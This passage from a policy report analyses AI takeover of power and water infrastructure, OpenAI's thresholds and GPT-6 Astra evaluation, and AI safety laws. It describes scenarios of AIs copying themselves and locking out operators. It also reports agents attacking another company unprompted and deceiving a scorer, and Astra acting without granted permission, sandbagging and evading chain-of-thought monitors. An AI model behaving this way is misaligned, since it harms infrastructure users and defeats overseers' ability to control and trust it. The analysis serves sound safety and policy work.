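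These comparisons show when a takeover becomes an emergency for the people who depend on the station, even if the attacker has not yet cut off any supply. They do not determine whether an attack is a takeover, since an attacker who meets the three-part test for eleven hours has still taken over the station. They also suggest that a larger tank would be cheap protection, because it gives engineers more time whether the intruder is a person or an AI.

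### From infrastructure to a society

Some writers fear that an attacker who controls a society's power, water and communications could go beyond causing a long emergency and come to control the society itself. To do this, the attacker must hold many systems at once, block recovery, use the threat of harm to make people obey, and keep this position for as long as it needs their obedience.

Kalra and Boudreaux spell out the first half of this argument. In their two scenarios, AI systems control essential services across one or more countries and stop people from intervening. The societies are in serious trouble, but no AI governs them. Neither AI makes demands. One acts to balance the grid, and the other undermines the services it protects without detecting that it is doing so. In both scenarios, people eventually take AI systems offline, although public services deteriorate and recovery is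 slow.

#### Holding many systems at once

Intruders have reached several organisations at once, as in Ukraine and the American water attacks, but keeping control of all those systems while their operators tried to regain it would be much harder. American water systems alone use many different controllers, layouts and procedures. A program written for one manufacturer's controller may not work on another's, and an intruder who understands one plant may not know which valve matters in the next.

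The best reply is that AI makes this variety less of an obstacle by reducing the time needed to study unfamiliar equipment, as it did for Claroty's researchers. Operators may also remove the variety themselves. In Kalra and Boudreaux's lockout scenario, one AI product works so well that operators across sectors adopt it within a few years. Because they have already installed it, it does not have to break into thousands of different systems.

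An attacker may not need to control every system. Water pumps and telephone networks need electricity, so someone who controls the grid can interrupt both. Somani and colleagues warn that failures of advanced AI could amplify existing vulnerabilities in other domains. Controlling the grid lets an attacker stop the water and perhaps restart it, but not run the waterworks, since nobody can operate a pump without electricity. This limited control might still be enough to make a threat.

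#### Blocking recovery

The strongest objection to counting a cyberattack as takeover is that staff may still be able to operate the equipment by hand. Ukrainian engineers restored power this way while their control rooms were still out of action. To hold a country's infrastructure, an attacker therefore has to prevent manual operation as well as control by computer.

But those engineers had only three companies to rescue. If every region lost its control rooms on the same day, there would be no neighbouring crews to borrow. In the lockout scenario, people struggle with limited staff and records they cannot open. Restoring a computer may also bring back the AI, because the AI is in the backups.

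Responders can then turn to physical force. Staff can cut a cable, police can enter a data centre, and an army can destroy one. But responders may not know where the AI is running. In another of the twelve scenarios, by Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, an AI copies itself to data centres around the world so that losing one does not stop it. Some of the computers might be in countries that refuse to help.

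Defenders can still succeed by force without finding every copy, because crews can disconnect the plant. The crews may have to replace controllers, leaving people without electricity during the work. Stix and colleagues list shutting down or replacing critical servers among the costly measures that stopping an AI might require. As at the pumping station, the defenders would end the takeover by accepting a disruption. An attacker cannot block recovery indefinitely if society can survive the disruption for long enough, so the attacker's position depends partly on how much hardship people will accept.

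Preparation also affects how large and lasting the loss is. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency" after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes responding to an out-of-control AI from building resilience beforehand, and notes that very little existing work covers what to do once control has been lost.

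#### Making people obey

Being able to stop a city's water gives an attacker power over the city only if people know what the attacker wants, believe the attacker will carry out the threat, and expect to be spared if they comply. An attacker who has already wrecked the grid has little left to bargain with, and one who has never shown that the threat is real may be ignored.

There is some reason to doubt that such threats are enough. From October 2022, Russia bombarded Ukraine's power system and caused widespread blackouts through the winter, yet Ukraine's government did not give in. Companies pay ransoms to recover their computers without letting the criminals run the business afterwards. A government might likewise grant one demand and then spend the next month installing manual switches.

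An attacker can demand less than surrender. A government that refuses to hand over power might still agree to release a prisoner, delay a law or leave a particular data centre alone. Each concession could do less harm than another week without electricity, and several together might give the attacker control over important decisions. The threat would also be greater if the attacker could single out a hospital or turn off the heating in January. Repeated demands would work only if the attacker kept control of the systems between them, which gives defenders time to remove the attacker.

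Officials can also come to obey an AI without being threatened. If they come to trust and rely on it to decide which districts get electricity, they may follow its advice because they can no longer judge it. Control of the grid would then give the AI political influence. It would be hard to say on which day the society had lost control, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem."

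#### Keeping the position

A society is not under an attacker's control if it obeys for a week and then recovers. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* suggests an AI might "exploit interdependencies in critical infrastructure to maintain influence". For example, an AI that ran both the grid and the telephone network could make it hard for engineers to restore one without the other. But engineers can build temporary links, and they would learn more about the attacker each time it responded.

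An AI acting alone also depends on the infrastructure it threatens. Its computers use electricity, their cooling systems may use water, and both need maintenance. A national blackout could shut down the AI once its data centres' backup generators ran out of fuel. Even without a blackout, it would need people to mine fuel, repair turbines and replace worn-out chips.

An AI that commands the grid could solve the first part of this problem by choosing who loses power. In Kalra and Boudreaux's blackout scenario, the AI systems control generation and hold back battery production to reduce demand, so they could plausibly keep their own data centres supplied. An AI could also run on computers in another country. Either way, it would still need workers who obey it, or machines that can do their jobs, to repair turbines.

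More ambitious scenarios deal with this by giving AI much more than infrastructure. In a 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no more capable than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, and that they could persuade or pay humans to act for them. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AIs already direct an economy of robots when they release biological weapons in 2030, and drones kill the survivors. The robots solve the maintenance problem, but the AIs defeat humanity with weapons rather than the threat of a blackout. Whether or not these scenarios are plausible, they lend little support to the claim that seizing power and water systems is enough to rule a society.

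The need for electricity does not restrain every attacker. A hostile state that uses an obedient AI to seize a foreign grid has its own power stations and repair crews at home, so it could hold the grid for months without endangering itself. But it may still face the other country's army, with its own generators and fuel.

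## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Nobody can measure how large or lasting a takeover is until it has begun, but AI developers have to decide before releasing a model whether it could help cause one. Several publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which capabilities would lead the developer to add safeguards, delay a model's release or stop developing it.

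OpenAI's framework deserves a close reading because the company has applied its highest cyber threshold to a real model. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had crossed that threshold, and began releasing the model two days later. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have written their own frameworks, so a gap in OpenAI's wording does not show that theirs have the same gap.

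### Severe harm and the five criteria

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the economic threshold is 2,000 times the $100 million threshold that the US government used in 2011 for a cyberattack on physical infrastructure. NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in losses, would have fallen far short of it. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safeguards cover smaller harms.

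The definition helps OpenAI choose which abilities to test for before any harm has occurred. The company tracks an ability most closely only when the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. The risk must be plausible, meaning someone can trace a path from the ability to the harm. It must be measurable by tests of the model, and the harm must be severe. The outcome must be "net new", meaning the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI. Finally, the outcome must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel the harm at once or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

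A long takeover of a power grid would count as "net new" more easily than a blackout would. No attacker is publicly known to have kept control of a grid for months despite its operators' efforts to regain it. Hackers cut power to 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015 without AI, so a regional blackout is not new for a well-resourced state, though it might be for a lone criminal.

OpenAI's last criterion fits a blackout better than a takeover that leaves the grid running. Households feel a power cut immediately, but an intruder who controls the grid and keeps the power on has caused no harm that anyone can feel. Whether the eventual harm is irremediable depends on what engineers can still do about it. "Irremediable" seems close to what Stix and colleagues call persistence, but they also count how hard it is to recover control, while OpenAI applies the term only to the harm. A takeover that harmed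 nobody would therefore not meet OpenAI's criterion, however long it lasted.

OpenAI judges that three areas currently meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. The framework has no separate category for infrastructure, so attacks on power and water fall under cybersecurity.

### High and Critical

Each area can have two thresholds. OpenAI calls a capability High if it significantly increases an existing risk, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

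In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. The threshold doesn't mention infrastructure or control, so a model that helped criminals break into ten thousand shops could meet it.

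A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken serious measures to protect it.

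The framework does not define "critical systems", a phrase that could include a power grid's controllers but could also mean widely used software. The adjoining explanation of the risk refers more clearly to infrastructure, warning that a single actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. The risk to industrial systems is therefore one reason for the threshold, but a model can cross it without attacking one.

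Neither threshold covers whether an attacker could control a plant, for example by running a pump, stopping staff from overriding the commands and withstanding attempts at removal. A working exploit gets an attacker into a computer, which may be one step towards commanding the pump.

At the High threshold, OpenAI must have security controls in place. It must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight.

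If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also reduce the safeguards it requires at a threshold, without changing the threshold itself. To do so, it must judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

In May 2026, OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with new laws. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The newer document uses a much lower harm threshold, taken from legal requirements: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. A grid attack that killed 60 people would exceed this threshold but fall far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of "severe harm".

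The governance framework divides cyber offence into three tiers. The upper two largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, but their examples also cover how long an intruder can last. Tier 2 includes long, stealthy campaigns, and Tier 3 includes resilience to defences and sustained operations without human intervention. These examples resemble the third part of the takeover test, but an intruder can sustain a campaign without commanding any machinery, as Volt Typhoon did for at least five years in some victims' office networks.

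### Thresholds for losing control of the AI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical threshold for models that undermine human control. It places these risks among its "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet consider ready for such thresholds. One category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Another covers models that act to undermine their safeguards, for instance by deceiving people.

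A third category, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources in ways that together cause severe harm. The definition excludes cases where the model also uses abilities tracked in other categories. An AI that copied itself and then hacked into a power grid would therefore come under cybersecurity, even if nobody could switch it off. The exclusion avoids counting one ability twice, but no threshold in the framework describes losing control of the AI and the grid at the same time.

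The cybersecurity category partly fills the gap. A model that can hack well might escape the sealed environment in which OpenAI runs it, or disable the monitoring. OpenAI therefore requires models that reach High in cybersecurity to have safeguards against misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, notes that no other category triggers these safeguards. It also expresses moderate concern that the cyber thresholds are badly placed.

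OpenAI goes further in its governance framework, which has three tiers for loss of control. Its definition of loss of control uses the EU Code's wording on directing, modifying or shutting down a model. It also covers models that evade a developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Sabotage is not among the listed crimes, but an AI that stopped a city's pumps against its developer's orders would still meet the earlier part of the definition.

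In Tier 2, a model can reliably evade several ways of detecting misbehaviour. In Tier 3, it surpasses the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control. One example is a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". This is the closest any of these texts comes to describing an attacker that withstands removal, but the countermeasures are taken by people trying to control the AI, not by a plant's operators. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for risks from AI improving itself.

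| Threshold | Does it name infrastructure? | Does it name control? | Harm behind it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, cybersecurity | No | No | Severe harm: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Secure the model; add safeguards before release and before wide internal use |
| Critical, cybersecurity | "Critical systems", undefined; industrial systems in the explanation | No | Severe harm, as above | Halt development until it has specified safeguards; apply them during development |
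| Cyber offence, Tier 3 | "Critical systems", undefined | No, though its examples include sustained operations | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Withhold the model unless safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable |
| Loss of control, Tier 3 | No | Yes, control of the AI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | As for cyber offence |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | No | Yes, resistance to shutdown | Severe harm | Study it; make it a tracked category if it meets the criteria |

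### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company would change its Preparedness Framework. The reasons given were the agents' break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's Critical threshold. The new approach would combine monitoring, alignment and security during training as well as release. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023, when OpenAI first published it.

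OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by the end of November 2026, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes parts of the new practice. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company also now believes it should train its most advanced models without live access to the internet. These steps would make an incident like the one at Hugging Face less likely, but they do not redefine High or Critical. The 2025 wording of the thresholds seems to be the newest, and OpenAI applied it to Astra.

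### The evidence that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. In the most direct tests, Astra was given the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in the browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to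 adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript. That score may be inflated, because in one case the model could not exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after its training data ended. Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

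An outside company, Irregular, gave a more mixed assessment. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and that neither model solved any in the highest category, Elite.

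This may not amount to exploiting "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's experts demonstrated attacks on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's successful cases included mobile phones and cloud databases. But the framework allows a judgement based on all the evidence and treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Applying the Critical designation to a doubtful case was cautious because the designation brings stricter duties.

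None of the tests named in the card's cybersecurity assessment involved operating industrial equipment. The closest is SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges when allowed four attempts. Some of the programs are firmware, the built-in software that runs devices. Understanding firmware could help someone attack a pump's controller, but the benchmark does not test whether a model can control physical equipment.

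OpenAI lists disruption of industrial control systems, operational technology or other critical infrastructure among its catastrophic scenarios for Astra. Two others are a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a major intrusion into international finance. For each scenario, OpenAI considers whether the model makes an attack cheaper, quicker or easier to sustain. The card gives no separate result for the infrastructure scenario.

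An intruder who breaks into ordinary computers is closer to a plant's controllers but does not yet control the physical process. The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is exceptionally good at getting into protected software, but it gives much less information about whether Astra could run a power station.

### The instruction to halt

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before the update.

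It is unclear when the instruction began to apply. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical. But OpenAI says in the governance framework that, as a precaution, it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. If it did the same here, the instruction applied from August.

OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of all its tool use. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it presents that mainly as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face. A large training run for future versions stayed on hold until 28 August.

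The best defence of this is that the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and the company listed controls in the same announcement that raised the possibility of Critical capability. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra's did.

Outsiders cannot compare the safeguards with a standard. An appendix to the 2025 framework gives examples of what the High standard requires, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an equivalent for Critical. OpenAI says a fuller internal report informed the decision but contains details that could help attackers. The announcements of 7 August and 1 September do not mention the halt instruction.

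*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already identified this gap, noting that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's actions fit the purpose of the rule reasonably well, since it stopped work it considered unsafe and added protections before resuming. They fit less well with the framework's order of events, in which the company would update its rules before it had such a model.

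### OpenAI's case for release, and its critics

OpenAI's case depends on the difference between what Astra can do and what its users can get it to do. In one test OpenAI describes, the standard version completed 2.4 percent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved security specialists, Astra completed 92 percent. The model's underlying ability is the same in both cases, and identity checks help determine who can use that ability.

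Some users will try to get around the restrictions with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests did not include the additional filters that OpenAI uses in its products. Four outside companies tested the model with the filters and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI acknowledges that there are probably some jailbreaks that can unlock many kinds of forbidden request.

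The safeguards also have to cover attacks that Astra starts without instructions. OpenAI created a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models get very difficult tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. In a note added to the card six days after release, OpenAI cautioned that not failing such tests does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

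A separate monitoring system checks Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, and can pause or end a conversation. The system runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. For its own research, OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. That could be too slow for an intrusion like the 16-minute one in Booz Allen Hamilton's laboratory, so cutting the research systems off from the internet matters more than a fast alarm.

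Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in the earlier incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. The framework's duties depend on such estimates of a model's capabilities.

Socket, a company that protects open-source software, argues in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as much better behaved. In simulations, Astra created fake identities and attacked the volunteers who maintain open-source projects. It sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without receiving it.

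OpenAI published these findings in the system card, which far fewer people read than a launch announcement. The findings also weaken one part of its case, because safeguards that restrict users do little about a model that acts without a user's approval. OpenAI depends on Astra's training and on the monitors to address that danger.

Astra may be harder to monitor than earlier models. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes sabotage a task unnoticed. OpenAI says these findings come mostly from tests in which it asked the model to evade its monitors. In the test modelled on Hugging Face, a monitor that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack.

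### Why developers measure capability

Developers base thresholds on capability because they can test a model's capabilities before anyone is hurt. They also have far more control over their models, whose release they can delay, than over other people's power stations and pumps, where they cannot install manual switches.

One drawback of this threshold is that a model can cross it when no takeover is possible. Astra became Critical by breaking into a browser and an operating system in a laboratory. If every water company had working manual switches and enough staff to use them, a takeover would be much harder, but Astra's score would not change. The threshold measures only what an attacker can do when no plant staff oppose it.

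The more worrying error is that a model below the Critical threshold could still help someone take over infrastructure, because the threshold concerns hardened targets and much infrastructure is not hardened. The controllers in the American water attacks of 2026 were reachable from the internet, so the attackers did not need unknown flaws in well-protected software to lock staff out. A model with modest capabilities could help someone find such controllers.

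The attacker in Monterrey had broken into the water utility's office network by January 2026. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February, so the break-in did not depend on an OpenAI model above that threshold.

Capability tests can also miss abilities that a model conceals. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and OpenAI instructed Astra to do it on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning detected the deception on fewer than 11 percent of the affected questions, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging by the model.

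Astra did this when told to, and nothing in the card suggests that it hid its cyber abilities on its own initiative. If it had, it probably would not have reached Critical. The danger is that a later model could be equally capable without giving its developer any reason to think so. A low score would then be weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

### Takeover and disruption under the same threshold

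None of OpenAI's thresholds separates takeover from disruption. A model that can destroy a grid's control equipment and one that can run the grid against its engineers' wishes are both Critical if they can devise new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. OpenAI has the same duties in each case. Its industrial scenario mentions only disruption, which involves less control than takeover but does not always cause less damage.

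The distinction between disrupting infrastructure and taking control of it hardly matters for deciding whether to release a model. The same refusals, filters and identity checks should keep a criminal from using the model for either purpose, and the developer cannot know in advance which plants have working manual controls. A threshold for takeover would also need a different kind of test, in which evaluators give a model control of a simulated plant and record how long it keeps control while a team of operators tries to regain it.

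The difference matters more once an attack is under way. If Astra were wrecking a grid's equipment, OpenAI could stop further damage by ending the conversation, but the broken equipment would still need repair. If Astra were running the grid from OpenAI's computers and issuing each command itself, ending the conversation could end the takeover at once. But it could also leave nobody controlling the grid until the engineers regained control, so OpenAI should call the control room first.

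## Harm thresholds in law and in government incident scales

Shutting down an AI that is running a power grid could cause a blackout. A 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when doing so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on advanced AI, but none mentions infrastructure in its definition of catastrophe.

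A law or an incident scale may count harm, such as deaths or wrecked property, loss of control over an AI or a plant, or interruption of service. These often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose an intruder changes the passwords on the controllers of every water utility in a large state. Staff can no longer command the pumps from their control rooms, but the pumps keep running on their old settings. This statewide lockout is a large loss of control, but it has not yet hurt anyone, damaged equipment or interrupted the water supply.

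### The bill that named critical infrastructure

The California Legislature's vetoed bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closer to covering such an attack than the law that replaced it. The "critical harms" it listed included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The bill's definition of critical infrastructure was similar to the USA PATRIOT Act's, but was based on effects on the state instead of the whole country.

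This wording covered both an AI that advises a human attacker and one that attacks under orders. It also covered a "series of cyberattacks", so damage at many small utilities could have added up to one critical harm. The bill did not define "damage", and a court might have included the cost of lost service. Even so, the statewide lockout would not have qualified until it caused casualties or costs on that scale.

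Developers would also have had to report "artificial intelligence safety incidents", which did not require any harm. An incident qualified if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, such as a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to. If an AI had locked out the utilities on its own initiative, its developer would probably have had to report it even while water service continued.

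In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He did not cite the infrastructure clause as a reason for the veto, but his criticism about deployment matters for plants that depend on AI, since a small model that runs a city's pumps may need closer supervision than a large one that drafts emails.

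The law Newsom signed a year later has the same weakness. It also covers models based on computing power, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

### Deaths, property and evading control

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would be enough.

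SB 53's billion-dollar threshold covers only property. Property can be intangible, so destroyed customer records might count, as a burst water main would, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The law does not mention lost output or the cost of interrupted service. On a plain reading, it would count any deaths in Stix and colleagues' blackout scenario but none of the $2.26 trillion cost, which comes entirely from undelivered electricity.

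All the harm must come from a "single incident". It is unclear whether lockouts at dozens of utilities over two weeks, like those in the American water attacks of 2026, would count as one incident or dozens. SB 1047 avoided this problem by counting a series of attacks together.

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

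SB 53 covers expert help with a nuclear weapon but not with an attack on a power grid. Its cyberattack clause applies only when a model acts without "meaningful" human oversight. It does not apply if a criminal directs the model step by step, as the attacker in Monterrey did with Claude, no matter how many people die. The case is less clear if a criminal starts the model and leaves it unattended, because nobody supervises the attack but the criminal ordered it and could have stopped it. SB 53 does not define "meaningful" oversight, so a court would have to decide.

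The clause on evading control is the closest SB 53 comes to loss of control over AI, but it covers an AI evading its developer or user, not an operator losing control of a plant. A water company that an AI attacks from outside is not the AI's developer and is usually not its user. If the company has handed its pumps to an AI, it is a user, and an AI that ignored its corrections would be evading its control. Even then, the risk would count as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause the required property damage.

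The same clause probably covers only models that escape people's control, so it wouldn't apply to an obedient model that a criminal had tricked into ignoring its safeguards. A prosecutor might argue that such a model had evaded its developer's control, but the law refers to a model that does the evading, and here the criminal did it.

### When a developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

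- access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or removal, without authorisation, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

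The law does not define "loss of control", but one injured person is enough to meet its harm threshold. Deception is the only kind of incident that counts without causing harm, but it does not count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

The draft bill set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an early analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature later lowered the number of deaths, but it also narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm, according to the committee's analysis of the amended bill. This presumably spares developers from reporting many false alarms, but also means that some early warnings go unreported.

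The change creates a gap in the law's shortest reporting deadline. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. If a model escapes its developer's control and seizes a city's water pumps, but nobody has been harmed yet, the event may not fit any of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident unless the model also deceived its developer. Read literally, SB 53 would not require the developer to warn anyone, even if the city would run out of water within hours.

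Without the deception clause, California would have no clear right to a report of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents attacked another company unprompted. Published accounts report no deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion. Even with the clause, lawyers could argue about whether the agents' deception of the test's automatic scorer counts as deceiving the developer to subvert its controls.

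SB 53 also gives some legal force to developers' own capability thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each failure to follow it. The law does not set the thresholds, so a developer does not have to treat attacks on poorly protected water utilities as seriously as attacks on hardened targets unless its framework says it will.

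### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature originally chose a higher threshold for its RAISE Act: 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the Act's original text with definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident that match California's. The codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

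Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of the other two states. In all three states, the lockout would not meet the definition if it threatened neither lives nor a billion dollars' worth of property.

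The states differ more over reporting. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. If an attack stopped the pumps in a town whose tank holds twelve hours of water, the town would run out before even the 24-hour deadline, so these reports are more useful for learning from an attack than for stopping one.

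New York's Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. After an attack on a water company, for example, a developer might point out that the company had removed its manual switches. That would be a fair point about the plant, but it would not show whether the developer had reported the incident on time.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers in Illinois to pay for an annual independent audit that checks whether they have complied with its requirements for frameworks and public reports. Those requirements don't include a test of how long a model could keep a plant's operators from regaining control.

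### "Management" and "irreversible" in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering loss of control of a plant. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes, one of which is "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". The others are death or serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss for the infrastructure outcome. It takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's directive on critical entities, under which a single pumping station can qualify.

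The Act lists management separately from operation, so the two words presumably mean different things. Operation most naturally means what the pumps do, and management means people's ability to direct them. If so, the statewide lockout would disrupt management from its first minute, even though operation continued as before. A takeover in which the attacker kept every tank full would also disrupt management.

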